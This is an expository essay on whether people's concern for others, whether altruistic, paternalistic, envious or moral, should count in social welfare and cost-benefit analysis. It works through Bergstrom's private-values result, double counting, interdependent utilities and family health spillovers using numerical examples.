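# Whether preferences about other people's lives should count in social welfare

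## Preferences, welfare and concern for others

Social welfare aggregation combines many people's preferences, or their welfare, into one ranking of outcomes. Governments do it when they weigh the costs and benefits of a road or a vaccine, and utilitarians do it when they ask which outcome has the most total wellbeing. People also have preferences about one another's lives. Parents want their children to thrive, some neighbours resent each other's good luck, and many voters have views on how strangers should live. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether these preferences should count.

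In *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, Bergstrom (2004) imagines two friends, Alice and Bob, who could rent a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month. Each would pay $100 a month for an extra room of their own, and another $50 for the other to have one. Should they count the benefits as $200, which includes only what each would pay for their own room, or as $300, which also includes what each would pay for the other's?

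The choice between the two sums can matter a good deal in practice. Bergstrom cites a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which Viscusi, Magat and Forrest asked people what they would pay to reduce a particular hazard. On average, people would pay about five times as much to reduce it for everyone in the state as for themselves alone, and about six times as much for everyone in the United States. The questions were hypothetical, and people may well have exaggerated their generosity. But even if only half of the extra amount they offered for the rest of the state were real, they would still pay twice as much for others' sake as for their own.

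### What goes into the sum

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule as a function that takes one input from each person, such as a vote, a preference ranking or a measure of welfare, and produces a single collective decision or ranking. Majority voting between two options is one such rule, and so is dictatorship, where the output always matches one fixed person's input. The definition doesn't specify what the inputs should be, and much of the dispute about concern for others is about that choice. The same rule can rank two outcomes one way when the inputs reflect everything people want, and the other way when they reflect how well people's own lives go.

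The utilitarian rule is a plain sum. Write W₁(x) for the first person's welfare in outcome x, W₂(x) for the second person's, and so on. Outcome x is then at least as good as outcome y when

W₁(x) + W₂(x) + … + Wₙ(x) ≥ W₁(y) + W₂(y) + … + Wₙ(y).

Adding up people's utilities makes sense only if one person's gain and another's loss can be measured in comparable units. Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 impossibility theorem prompted much of the modern work on aggregation, held that comparing utility between people has no meaning.

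Cost-benefit analysis works with money instead. A person's willingness to pay for a change is the most money they would give up to get it, which is the amount that would leave them exactly as satisfied as before. In Bergstrom's notation, it is the w that solves U(x − w, y′) = U(x, y), where x is now the person's private consumption, y the current public goods and y′ the public goods after the change. For someone who dislikes the change, w is negative. The analyst adds up everyone's w and compares the total with the cost of the project.

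Adding up what people would pay can give a different answer from the utilitarian sum. Suppose a new bus route would save a cleaner an hour's walk each day but spoil a landowner's view. The cleaner would pay at most $20 a month to have the route, and the landowner would pay $60 a month to prevent it. Even if the buses cost nothing to run, the route fails the willingness-to-pay test. A utilitarian might still favour it, because $20 may be a real sacrifice for the cleaner and $60 hardly noticeable to the landowner. Willingness to pay reflects how much money people have as well as how much they care, so a rich person's mild concern for a stranger can count for more than a poor person's strong concern.

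### What people want and what is good for them

To prefer one outcome to another is to rank it higher, all things considered. A person's welfare is how well their life goes for them. Treating the two as the same does little harm when a selfish, well-informed person is choosing a winter coat. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori 2026) gives the example of a wealthy person who cares about fairness and supports a more progressive tax, under which they would pay more and consume less. This person prefers the new tax, but may not be better off under it.

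Mark Overvold put forward a starker case in 1980, which Heathwood (2011) examines at length in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*. A father who cannot afford college for his four sons gives up his life so that his life insurance will pay for it. He knows he is giving up a long and reasonably happy life, but he prefers the outcome in which he dies and his sons flourish. If the best outcome for a person is simply the one they prefer when fully informed, then the father has done what is best for himself and sacrificed nothing, which is absurd. Overvold argued more generally that, on such a theory, no informed and voluntary act could ever be a sacrifice.

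Overvold's own remedy was to count towards a person's welfare only those desires that, roughly, involve the person. Heathwood thinks this excludes too much. If I most want my team to win tonight, and it does, then surely something has gone well for me. Heathwood would count every desire, but he would add up how far each life satisfies the desires the father would have while living it, instead of asking which whole life the father prefers. The long life contains many more satisfactions, so by this measure it is better for the father, although he prefers the short one.

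This may save the idea that welfare consists in getting what one wants, but it does not justify inferring a person's welfare from their choices. A vote or a willingness to pay is a ranking of outcomes made at the time of choosing, and Heathwood gives up that kind of ranking as a measure of what is good for someone. The father still prefers what is worse for him, whether we count all of his desires or only some.

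Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that welfare cannot be the same thing as the satisfaction of preferences, because people's preferences are not always self-interested and people make mistakes. On their view, economists can still use preferences as evidence of welfare when people are attending to their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them. A figure that mixes what people want for themselves with what they want for others does not meet these conditions. Sarch (2015) replies that economists have more work to do before they can rely on even self-interested preferences as evidence.

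Concern for others sometimes changes how well one's own life goes. In 1977 Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy, where another person's fortunes affect one's own welfare, from commitment, where one acts for a reason unrelated to one's own welfare. Sen's example of sympathy was being made sick by knowing that others are being tortured. Someone who campaigns against torture because it is wrong, regardless of how they feel about it, acts from commitment. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, points out that sympathy need not lead to action, as when a mother hears that her son has recovered and is better off at once, though she did nothing to bring it about. Satisfying a preference about someone else may therefore affect one's own happiness a lot, a little or not at all.

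### Private utility and social utility

Economists who write about altruism usually separate the two sides of a person with two functions. Private utility, written v, is how well a person's own life goes by their own lights, leaving out their concern for others. Social utility, written U, represents the person's full preferences, concern for others included. If Alice cares about Bob's private utility half as much as about her own, then

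U(Alice) = v(Alice) + ½ v(Bob).

The $100 that Alice would pay for her own room comes from v. The further $50 appears only in U.

The split is a little artificial. In Bergstrom's model, v depends only on a person's own consumption and the public goods they enjoy. The mother's relief at her son's recovery is therefore included in U but not in v, although by Sen's account it is part of her welfare. This makes private utility narrower than welfare for anyone who feels sympathy. Anyone who argues for counting only v has to explain why that relief should be left out.

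Other-regarding preferences are preferences about how other people fare or behave. They come in several kinds, and arguments that work for one kind often fail for another.

Pure altruism is concern for another person's wellbeing as that person judges it. A woman who gives her brother money for his birthday, because he knows best what he would enjoy, is a pure altruist towards him. In the formula for Alice, Bob's tastes enter only through v(Bob), so whatever makes his life better in his own judgment pleases her too.

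Paternalistic altruism is concern for another person that does not follow that person's own priorities. An uncle might gladly pay for his nephew's dentist but refuse to give him the same sum in cash, knowing he would spend it on concert tickets. Vimefall, Persson and colleagues (2021), in *Is prevention of suicide worth less?*, distinguish paternalistic from pure altruism formally. A pure altruist's utility depends on the other person's utility, whereas a paternalistic altruist's depends on a particular ingredient of it, such as health. When that ingredient is safety, economists call this safety-focused altruism. Mori cites experimental evidence of paternalistic altruism from a 2007 study by Jacobsson and colleagues, in which people preferred giving others a health treatment to giving them cash.

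Malice and envy, unlike benevolent concern, involve wanting other people to do worse. For example, an office worker might be pleased that a rival's promotion fell through, even though the worker was never going to get the job.

Preferences based on moral conviction are harder to classify, because they need not involve any feeling for or against particular people. A man who never gambles may want a betting shop in a distant town closed, although he knows none of its customers. Many such preferences are what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called external preferences, meaning preferences about the goods or opportunities other people get.

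The same choice can come from different motives. A wealthy voter may favour a higher tax out of sympathy with the poor, a belief about justice, or dislike of people who are wealthier still. A vote or a sum of money does not show which motive is behind it, so a rule that counts some of these motives and excludes others would need another way to tell them apart.

*Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews three decades of experiments in which people divide real money, usually with an anonymous stranger they will never meet again. It uses a simple model in which a person's utility is a weighted average of their own payoff and the stranger's, and the weights depend on whether the person has less than the stranger or more. Altruists put a positive weight on the stranger's payoff in both cases, and spiteful people put a negative weight on it in both. Inequality-averse people put a negative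 weight on it when they have less and a positive weight when they have more, so the same person is benevolent or hostile depending on who is ahead.

In four broad population samples, two from Germany and one each from Denmark and the United States, 8 to 14 per cent of people were classified as envious or spiteful, 5 to 20 per cent as selfish, 12 to 47 per cent as altruistic and 23 to 68 per cent as inequality-averse. These ranges are wide, and how people treat a stranger's payoff in an experiment is weak evidence of what they want for their sister or for gamblers in another town. The experiments also use only money payoffs, so they cannot separate pure from paternalistic concern. Still, the results suggest that concern for others is too common to ignore and that some of it is envious or spiteful.

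### Changes that everyone could welcome

The Pareto principle seems to avoid the dispute over comparing different people's welfare. It holds that one outcome is socially better than another if everyone prefers it. A stronger version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states in terms of welfare, adds that an outcome is better if it is worse for nobody and better for at least one person.

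Few real projects please everyone as they stand, so economists look for a potential Pareto improvement, a change whose costs could be shared so that someone gains and nobody loses. Bergstrom proves that the money test identifies such changes when people are selfish, because a project is then a potential Pareto improvement exactly when total willingness to pay exceeds its cost. If the total exceeds the cost, charging each person slightly less than the most they would pay can still cover the project and leaves everyone better off. Conversely, if some way of sharing the cost leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off, then nobody pays more than their maximum and somebody pays less, so the maximums add up to more than the cost.

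In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging reforms by whether the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they did so. Hicks was uneasy about reforms that left the losers uncompensated, writing that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". Bergstrom treats passing the test as only a first step, after which somebody must still work out who would actually pay and benefit.

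The proof also assumes that people are selfish, so the most each person would pay does not depend on what others have to pay. This no longer holds if people care about each other, because they then count a friend's expense partly as their own loss.

The Pareto principle also becomes ambiguous. If every wealthy person in a country shared the preferences of Mori's voter, the higher tax might have unanimous support. It would then be a Pareto improvement judged by U, but judged by v it would be a transfer that made the rich worse off and the poor better off, so the principle could not settle whether it was an improvement.

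### Too much weight and too little

In practice economists have mostly worked with something like v. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, describes this convention and quotes Marc Fleurbaey's explanation that theorists set altruism and jealousy aside so that people's shares will not depend on how much goodwill or ill will happens to exist in the population. Manski takes this as a remark about keeping the analysis simple, but it is also a serious moral reason, since a person with few friends has done nothing to deserve a smaller share. Manski also quotes an objection to the convention from the published version of the review by Fehr and Charness, who find it odd that a discipline committed to respecting people's preferences should compute optimal policies for a population that cares only about its own consumption.

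Both sides have an error to fear, and a single family can show the two together. Suppose a sister cares only about her own life, while her brother gives her welfare nine times the weight he gives his own:

U(sister) = v(sister)

U(brother) = 0.1 v(brother) + 0.9 v(sister)

Adding the two gives 0.1 v(brother) + 1.9 v(sister). This sum gives the sister's welfare too much weight, because it counts her welfare in full once and then almost in full again through her brother's concern for her. His own welfare gets too little weight because he is generous. A planner who maximised this sum would take eighteen units of wellbeing from him to give her one.

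The loss on the brother's side isn't due only to the numbers chosen. Mori reports a 2026 result by Eden and Piacquadio about people whose utility has a self-regarding part, which concerns their own consumption, and an other-regarding part, which concerns everyone's. According to the result, any measure of social welfare that rises with each person's full utility depends almost entirely on the other-regarding parts.

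Mori's own theorem supports the opposite conclusion. It assumes that society should defer to a person whenever only that person's prospects are at stake. If each person's concern for themselves is also separable from their concern for others, and society ranks risky prospects by their expected utility, then society must use a weighted sum of self-regarding utilities. People's concern for others can then affect only the weights. Mori gives up the Pareto principle to get this result, so society may reject a change that all its members want.

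## What double counting means

Giving the sister's welfare almost double weight is an example of what critics call double counting, but the phrase covers several things. In some groups, including people's concern for each other multiplies everyone's welfare by the same number and changes no decision, while in others it gives extra weight to people whom many others love. Economists also use the phrase when an analyst includes Alice's pleasure in Bob's new room but forgets her regret at his share of the rent, although that is really an omission. Dworkin used it in his argument against external preferences.

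### How concern becomes weight

Suppose that everyone's social utility is a simple sum, as Alice's was. Write aᵢⱼ for the weight that person i gives to person j's private utility. Then

Uᵢ = vᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where the sum runs over everyone except i. (Here everyone gives their own life a weight of 1, whereas the brother gave his only 0.1.) Now add up everyone's U and collect the terms that contain one person's private utility. Person j's v appears once in j's own utility, with a weight of 1, and again in the utility of each person who cares about j. The total is therefore

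Σᵢ Uᵢ = Σⱼ (1 + Σᵢ aᵢⱼ) vⱼ.

Each person's weight is 1 plus the total concern other people have for them. How much a person cares about others does not affect their own weight.

In a village of 101 people who each give everyone else a weight of 0.01, every villager has a total weight of 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2. The social total is therefore double the sum of private utilities, and it ranks every pair of outcomes in the same order. The ranking also stays the same if people care about some more than others, as long as each person receives the same total concern. If five friends sit in a circle and each cares only about the friend on their left, with a weight of 0.5, all five have a total weight of 1.5. The rescaling is harmless if it applies to losses as well as gains. The analyst who forgets Alice's regret about the rent breaks that condition.

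The case is different when concern is unequal. Suppose a clinic has one free course of physiotherapy. It would be worth 10 to Ann, who has just moved to the city and whom nobody knows. It would be worth 8 to Ben, who has two friends who each give his welfare a weight of 0.3.

| | Ann gets the treatment | Ben gets the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's private utility | 10 | 8 |
| Friends' concern | 0 | 2 × 0.3 × 8 = 4.8 |
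| Sum of social utilities | 10 | 12.8 |

The treatment goes to Ann if we compare private values, but to Ben if we compare social utilities. Ben's weight is 1.6, so he would get the treatment as long as it was worth more than 6.25 to him. With ten such friends, his weight would be 4, and the treatment would only have to be worth more than 2.5 to him. If his two friends cared just as much about Ann, the totals would be 16 for her and 12.8 for him, so she would get the treatment.

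The formula also covers hostility, which makes some of the a's negative. If a man has four enemies who each give his welfare a weight of −0.3, its total weight is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. A planner who added up social utilities would treat anything good that happened to him as a loss.

Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, objects to such sums with an example of two people. The man cares only about himself, and the woman gives his welfare half the weight of her own. In one outcome his welfare is 2 and hers is 7. In the other his is 6 and hers is 2. The first outcome has more total welfare, 9 against 8, but the second has more total utility, 11 against 10, because the sum counts his welfare one and a half times. The woman prefers the first outcome, by 8 to 5, so counting her concern for the man leads a planner who maximizes total utility to choose the outcome she likes less.

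Ng uses the case of neglectful parents to answer a possible objection, that the man deserves the extra half because the woman cares about him and he doesn't care about her. The law intervenes when parents give their children's welfare too little weight, and it should aim to make the children count as much as the parents and no more. Similarly, a planner who already gives the man's welfare its full weight has no reason to add the woman's concern for him.

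This argument assumes that a person's full weight is 1, measured in welfare. A defender of social utilities can reply that the sum includes each person's utility exactly once, and that the figure of one and a half appears only when someone converts the result into welfare. The addition is correct, and the two sides disagree about whether equality means giving equal weight to what each person wants or to how well each person's life goes.

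Even when everyone has the same amount of concern to give, one of these two kinds of equality can hold without the other. In *Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks*, Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson (2019) let each person divide one unit of weight between their own satisfaction and other people's. In their example, four people choose between three options. Each person's favourite is worth two points to them, their second choice one and their last choice nothing. Option A, the favourite of two people, has the most points. Once the model includes their concern for each other, the four people's weights become 0.7, 0.4, 1.5 and 1.4, and option B wins. Only one person has B as their favourite, but that person's weight is 1.5.

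### When concern feeds back on itself

In the formula so far, Ben's friends care about his private utility. But people who love someone often want them to be happy overall, and that includes the happiness they get from other people. *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) discusses Bell and Keeney's example of a couple having a meal together. She enjoys her food, which pleases him, which pleases her, and so on without end.

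Economists describe such cases with interdependent utilities, in which each person's social utility depends on other people's social utility:

Uᵢ = vᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ Uⱼ.

With everyone's utilities stacked in a column and the weights arranged in a square table A, this becomes U = v + AU. Moving AU to the left gives (I − A)U = v, where I is the identity matrix, and so

U = (I − A)⁻¹ v.

For two people who each give the other a weight of 0.5, the equations are U₁ = v₁ + 0.5U₂ and U₂ = v₂ + 0.5U₁. Putting the second into the first gives U₁ = v₁ + 0.5v₂ + 0.25U₁, and solving for each person's utility gives

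U₁ = (4/3)v₁ + (2/3)v₂

U₂ = (2/3)v₁ + (4/3)v₂.

The two utilities add up to 2(v₁ + v₂). One extra unit of private utility for either person adds 1 directly, then 0.5 through the other's concern for them, then 0.25 through their own concern in return, and the series 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … approaches 2. Without the feedback, the multiplier would be 1.5. Either multiplier is the same for both people, so the ranking of outcomes by total utility doesn't change. Even with the feedback, the two people can prefer different outcomes, as Simon and colleagues confirm, because each gives their own private utility twice the weight of the other's.

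Bergstrom notes that, under reasonable conditions, people whose utilities depend on each other's also have social utilities that depend only on everyone's private utility. The feedback between people's utilities therefore changes the weights, but a planner who adds up the social utilities is still using a weighted sum of private utilities.

Where concern is unequal, the change in the weights can be large. If Ben and his two friends care about each other's happiness in this fuller sense, with a weight of 0.3 in each direction between Ben and each friend but no special concern between the friends, the total from treating him rises from 12.8 to about 15.6. The family in the restaurant example also changes its choice again. With feedback, the fourth person's weight rises from 1.4 to 2.36 and the third person's falls from 1.5 to 0.65, so Option C now wins, although it came last when only the points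 counted. Leaving out the family's concern, including it without feedback, and including it with feedback each select a different option, even though the family's tastes stay the same.

The feedback converges only if the two people's concern for each other is not too strong. If they give each other's utility weights of a and b, each round trip multiplies the effect by ab, so the series converges when ab is less than 1. A mother can give her son's utility a weight of 1.5 if he gives hers only 0.5, because the product is 0.75. If both weights are 1, adding the two equations gives v₁ + v₂ = 0, so a solution exists only if their private utilities cancel out. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) gives an example with no solution, in which each person's utility equals the other's plus 1.

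If both weights are 2, the equations have a solution, but an absurd one:

U₁ = −(v₁ + 2v₂)/3.

According to this formula, two people who love each other are both worse off whenever something good happens to either of them. Ray and Vohra quote David Pearce's explanation of the problem. If the first person loses one unit, the second loses two out of sympathy, the first then loses four more, and the losses keep growing without end. The negative formula satisfies the equations, but no plausible process of people reacting to each other would lead to it.

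In a large group, even very mild concern for others can stop the feedback from converging. If n people each give everyone else's utility a weight of a, the feedback converges only when (n − 1)a is less than 1. In the village of 101 people, a weight of 0.01 doubled everyone's welfare when the villagers cared about each other's private utility. If they care about each other's social utility instead, the same weight makes the total infinite, because (n − 1)a is exactly 1. When all weights are zero or positive, the feedback converges if each person's weights on other people add up to less than 1. The matrix I − A then has a dominant diagonal, and Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, uses the theory of such matrices to study when interdependent utilities are well behaved.

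A different problem can arise when one person's concern for another isn't a simple multiple of the other's utility. Ray and Vohra describe a couple in which each person's utility is the square root of the other's. Both could have a utility of 0 or both could have a utility of 1 with everything else in their lives the same, so a planner would have no single utility for each person to add up.

Bell and Keeney concluded that people's altruistic values should include only other people's private values, partly because anything else would lead to double counting and an endless calculation. Simon and colleagues reply that the equations can be solved all at once. They also make the weights in each person's function add up to 1, which rules out cases where the utilities grow without limit. This is a good answer to the worry about an endless calculation, but it doesn't settle whether a planner should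 add up the solutions. In their model, if one person gives their own private value a weight of 0.8 and the other gives theirs 0.4, the solved utilities add up to about 1.45v₁ + 0.55v₂, so the more self-centred person's private value gets nearly three times the weight of the other's. Simon and colleagues say they are not trying to determine the best outcome for society.

### Whether Ben's friends gain anything

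Someone who wants to add up social utilities can naturally reply that the planner counts each person's gain only once. When Ben gets the treatment, his two friends also become happier, and their happiness is separate from his. Leaving out the 4.8 would mean ignoring the friends' happiness because of its cause.

Salehi-Abari and colleagues reason similarly. They treat concern for others as part of a person's own happiness, and they report that in simulated groups, ignoring it usually leads to worse decisions for the members. But they judge those decisions by utilities that already include the concern. No rule that ignores it could do better on that measure than one that counts it, so the simulations can only show how often the two approaches disagree and how much utility is lost by ignoring the concern.

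Ng accepts the reply only for some kinds of concern. He distinguishes minding, which affects how happy you are, from concerning, which affects only what you prefer. This is close to Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment. Parents' grief when their child is ill is minding. If they would also give up more of their own happiness for the child than they get back in relief and pride, their willingness to make that extra sacrifice is concerning. Ng would count minding but leave out concerning, since the planner has already given the child's welfare its full weight.

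Economists had told Ng that concerning couldn't exist, because anyone who chooses to help must be happier for having done so. He answers with a thought experiment in which the Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. The first sends you to a life of bliss and everyone else to hell. The second gives you a very slightly less blissful life and everyone else a good one. Whichever you press, you will forget this world, so you will never feel guilty or proud. Ng would press the second without hesitation, and he thinks most people would too. Anyone who does so can't be doing it for their own happiness. The example shows that such preferences are possible, but not that they are common. Ng thinks minding is more widespread.

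The distinction can affect whether Ann or Ben should be treated. Suppose one of Ben's friends visits him every week and would be delighted by his recovery, while the other lives abroad and will never hear about it. They have equally strong preferences for his recovery. If the first friend's delight adds the full 2.4 units, treating Ben produces 10.4 units of happiness, slightly more than Ann's 10. If only half of her preference reflects what she would feel, the total is 9.2 and Ann should have the treatment. The friend abroad adds no happiness in either case. In Ng's view, the right quantity therefore lies between private utility, which leaves out the first friend's delight, and social utility, which includes the second friend's wish.

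Ng can exclude the wish of the friend abroad because he takes welfare to be happiness. If Heathwood is right that every desire counts toward welfare, the friend gains when Ben recovers. On that theory, the full 12.8 is a sum of three people's welfare, and the charge of double counting fails. Whether including the friend's wish counts Ben's welfare twice therefore depends on what welfare is.

Even on Ng's view, people whom others love keep an advantage. He describes a lottery to decide which of two people will die. They are alike in age and ability, but one has no close friends and the other has many relatives who would suffer terribly. Most people, he says, would hope that the second one survives. That seems right, and it is a good reason to count grief when judging how bad an outcome is. But someone can hope for one result and still think it would be wrong to rig the lottery, so the example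 does not show that the friendless person should have a smaller chance of living.

If the man's four enemies really enjoy his misfortunes, that cruel pleasure is part of their happiness, just as the delight of Ben's friend is part of hers. Ng says that feelings of happiness or sadness about an event should certainly count in judging it, and he makes no exception for cruel enjoyment. But he allows that in practice a government may have to disregard many preferences about others, even when they affect people's happiness, because counting them would be difficult or have bad side effects.

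### Patients with and without families

Health economists face choices like the one between Ann and Ben, because illness affects patients' families as well as patients. In *A Framework for Including Family Health Spillovers in Economic Evaluation*, Al-Janabi, van Exel and colleagues (2016) propose a multiplier: a treatment's total effect on the health of patients and their families, divided by its effect on the patients alone. If the utility gains to Ben and his friends in the example were health gains, Ben's multiplier would be 1.6.

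The framework uses one multiplier for the new treatment and another for the care the health service would give up to pay for it. Suppose a new drug would give its patients 10 extra years of healthy life and displace care that gives other patients 12. If both multipliers are 1.5, the totals are 15 and 18, so the drug still ranks lower and the rescaling is again harmless. If the drug's multiplier stays at 1.5 but the multiplier for the displaced care is only 1.1, the totals are 15 and 13.2, and the drug ranks higher because its patients' families gain more from their recovery.

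There is good reason to think that relatives' losses are real. *Measuring and valuing spillover effects in caregivers and families* (Dang, Tabinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies and separates the effects of caring for a patient, such as exhaustion, from the effects of caring about one. It includes evidence that a serious illness in the family increases anxiety and depression even among relatives who provide no care. These relatives mind in Ng's sense, which a survey of what people would pay for a stranger's health could not establish. In some analyses of treatments for Alzheimer's disease and childhood illness, including family health and unpaid care reduced the estimated cost of each unit of health gained by 31 to 42 per cent.

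The size of these effects is less certain. Of the 81 quantitative studies in the review, 57 relied mainly on data from a single point in time. Dixon and Round (2019), in *Caring for Carers*, warn that such data can't show whether a carer's poor health came from the caring or would have happened anyway, particularly when the carer is old and frail too. Analysts can also literally count a carer's exhaustion twice, if they record it as lost health and then include it again in the price they put on her hours of care.

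Dixon and Round also worry about fairness. They cite Basu and Meltzer, who asked whether anyone wants to value married people's health more highly than unmarried people's. Even if an extra year of health counts equally for patients and relatives, a year for a patient with a large family will count for more than a year for a patient who lives alone. Old people tend to have fewer relatives and friends who could care for them, so counting benefits to relatives and friends could move money from the old to the young.

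Having a family can also count against a patient. Dixon and Round imagine an elderly man who would die without treatment, but who would survive it severely disabled and need care for the rest of his life. The strain of caring for him would permanently damage his carer's health. If the treatment is only just worth its cost when the health service considers him alone, including the carer's loss would mean refusing to treat him, while still treating a man with the same illness who has nobody to look after him.

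## Bergstrom's result on altruism that respects other people's tastes

If Alice and Bob split the extra $250 a month in rent for the larger apartment, each would pay $125 for a room that is worth $100 to them, so each would be $25 a month worse off on private grounds. Their affection doesn't make up for this. Alice wants Bob to be happy, but he would lose $25 a month too, so her concern for him is another reason to stay where they are.

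Bergstrom therefore counts their concern for each other in the costs as well as the benefits. The full benefits are $300, made up of $200 from the rooms they would use themselves and $100 from each other's rooms. The full costs are $375, made up of the $250 rent and another $125 because each minds the other's payment half as much as their own. The costs exceed the benefits, just as they do when concern is left out of both and $200 is compared with $250. Comparing $300 with $250 is a mistake because it includes their concern for each other only in the benefits.

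The same reasoning works for any rent. Call the extra rent p and suppose that they split it equally. Each person's private utility, measured in dollars, changes by 100 − p/2. Alice's social utility is her own private utility plus half of Bob's, so it changes by

(100 − p/2) + ½(100 − p/2) = 150 − ¾p,

and Bob's changes by the same amount. They both gain if the rent is below $200 and both lose if it is above. At $250 each loses $37.50. (The appendix to the 2004 working paper prints the gain as 150 − 3p/2 and the threshold as $100. This is an arithmetical slip, and the main text of the paper has the correct figure of $200.)

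An unequal split wouldn't make the apartment worth renting for both Alice and Bob at $250. However they divide the rent p, their changes in social utility add up to 1.5 × (200 − p), which is negative whenever the rent is above $200, so at least one of them must lose. But their affection widens the range of splits they would accept. At a rent of $180, two selfish flatmates would each agree to pay anything from $80 to $100. Alice and Bob would each agree to pay anything from $60 to $120, because the other's saving partly makes up for paying more.

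Neither Ng nor Bergstrom assumes that Alice's concern for Bob deserves less respect than her wish for a study. Ng left such concern out because a planner has already given everyone's welfare its full weight. Bergstrom judges the apartment by everything Alice and Bob want, including what they want for each other, and finds that their private values are enough to tell whether they could both gain.

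### From small changes to whole projects

Bergstrom first made this argument in 1982, in a chapter on the value of life and safety. The economist Michael Jones-Lee, who later extended the result to some kinds of paternalistic concern, called it "rather arresting". It applies to pure altruists, whose social utility has the form

Uᵢ = Uᵢ(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ),

where Uᵢ goes up when the person's own private utility goes up and never goes down when someone else's does. The formula need not be a simple weighted sum like Alice's, as long as other people's lives enter only through their private utilities.

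The 1982 argument was about Pareto optima, states in which no available change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose a change would raise everyone's private utility. Pure altruists would all welcome it, since each of them would gain and so would everyone they care about. A state that is optimal by their full preferences therefore leaves no such change available, so it must also be optimal by their private ones.

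In 1954 Paul Samuelson showed that, when people are selfish, their marginal rates of substitution for a public good add up to its marginal cost at an optimum. A person's marginal rate of substitution is the amount of money they would give up for one more small unit of the good. If three neighbours would pay $4, $3 and $1 a month for another hour of street lighting, and the hour costs $6, they have too little lighting, because together they would pay $8. By Bergstrom's argument, neighbours who are fond of each other should use the same amounts and ignore what each would pay for the others to have light.

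This condition describes a place that already has the right amount of lighting. A government deciding whether to build a hospital seldom starts from an optimum, and a hospital isn't a small change. So in the paper he circulated in 2004 and published in 2006, Bergstrom asks about projects of any size, from any starting point.

He defines a person's private value for a project as the w that solves v(x − w, y′) = v(x, y). This is the earlier formula for willingness to pay, with private utility in place of social utility. A project passes the private-values test if the sum of everyone's w is more than its cost.

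Any project that passes is a potential Pareto improvement for pure altruists. The earlier proof for selfish people shows that some way of sharing the cost raises everyone's private utility, which also raises the social utility of pure altruists.

That last step requires people to feel goodwill, or at least indifference, toward each other. Suppose two rivals each care only about how far ahead of the other they are, so that each one's social utility is their own private utility minus the other's. Any project that raises one rival's social utility then lowers the other's by the same amount, so no project could be a Pareto improvement for them, however large its private benefits.

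Like the test for selfish people, this test doesn't determine who will actually pay. It also can't settle the choice between Ann and Ben, where treating one means leaving the other untreated and without compensation.

### Good projects that the test rejects

A project can fail the private-values test and still be a potential Pareto improvement, because people will sometimes accept a private loss to benefit someone they care about. In some of these cases, the project itself contributes nothing to the improvement, so they don't show a serious fault in the test.

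Suppose that 100 well-off people live near one poor man, and each of them values an extra dollar for him at 5 cents. Nobody gives him anything, because a giver would spend $1 for something they value at only 5 cents. If all 100 gave a dollar, however, each would get a result they value at $5 for $1. Suppose the council then proposes a $40 statue that nobody wants to look at, so its private value is zero. The council could collect a dollar from each of the 100, spend $40 on the statue and give the remaining $60 to the poor man. Each giver would then have paid $1 for a result they value at $3. Everyone prefers this to the status quo, so the statue counts as a potential Pareto improvement.

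All the benefit comes from the gift, and a gift of $100 without the statue would do more good. Bergstrom rules out such cases by considering only starting points that are distributionally efficient, meaning that no redistribution of private goods would be a Pareto improvement if the public goods stayed the same. In the example, the neighbours would first have to give the poor man money until no further giving would be a Pareto improvement. After that, any improvement from a plan that included the statue would have to be due to the statue itself.

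Real societies fail this demanding condition if most rich people would gladly pay more to relieve poverty provided other rich people did the same. In a society that fails the condition, a project that fails the private-values test might still be part of a package that everyone would welcome. But its supporters should have to explain why the government can't make the transfer without the project. Similarly, Bergstrom asks people who defend failing projects among the selfish to show that private goods could not achieve the same redistribution more efficiently.

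Even when the starting point is distributionally efficient, the test can reject a good project. Flores (2002), in *Non-paternalistic altruism and welfare economics*, calls this a selfish test error. According to the thesis *The Value of Public Goods in Altruistic Societies*, his model has one altruist and a set of beneficiaries, and the error can arise when a project costs more than the sum of private values but less than the sum that includes the altruist's concern.

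For example, Sam uses a wheelchair in a town where most shops and cafés have steps. He has $100 a week to spend, and each dollar gives him one unit of private utility. If the town built ramps, each dollar would give him 1.5 units, because he could get into the places where he wants to spend it. The ramps would cost $40 a week. Sam would pay at most $33.33 for them, since the remaining $66.67 would give him the same 100 units he has now. His sister Ruth can manage the steps, so her private value for the ramps is zero, and they fail the test.

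Ruth, however, gives Sam's private utility 0.9 times the weight of her own. She doesn't give him money, because each dollar would cost her one unit and bring her only 0.9 through his gain. Sam, who is selfish in this example, doesn't give her any either, so the starting point is distributionally efficient. Now suppose Ruth pays for the ramps. Sam's private utility rises from 100 to 150. Ruth values that gain at 0.9 × 50 = 45 and pays only 40, so both are better off, although the project fails the private-values test.

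The test goes wrong because the ramps change how much good money does for Sam. Flores traces the error to this kind of dependence between public goods and the distribution of income. He also shows that the error can't occur when selfish utilities are transferable, which means that a dollar moved from one person to another moves the same amount of private utility, whatever public goods there are. If the starting point is distributionally efficient, no redistribution of money can please everyone. With transferable utilities, a project that fails the test shrinks the total private utility available to share out, so people could do better by redistributing money without the project than they could with it. The project therefore can't please everyone either. Alice and Bob's private utilities are transferable, and neither wants to hand the other cash, so $200 is the exact threshold for them.

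### Which direction to move

Bergstrom accepts that no test based only on private values can identify all potential Pareto improvements and only those. But a government can still use private values to decide whether to look for improvements by providing more or less of a public good.

Bergstrom adapts Samuelson's condition. A public good passes the private-values Samuelson test if people's private marginal rates of substitution add up to more than the marginal cost, and fails if they add up to less. His theorem is that, from a distributionally efficient starting point, increasing the good can be a potential Pareto improvement only if the good does not fail this test, and decreasing it can be one only if the good does not pass.

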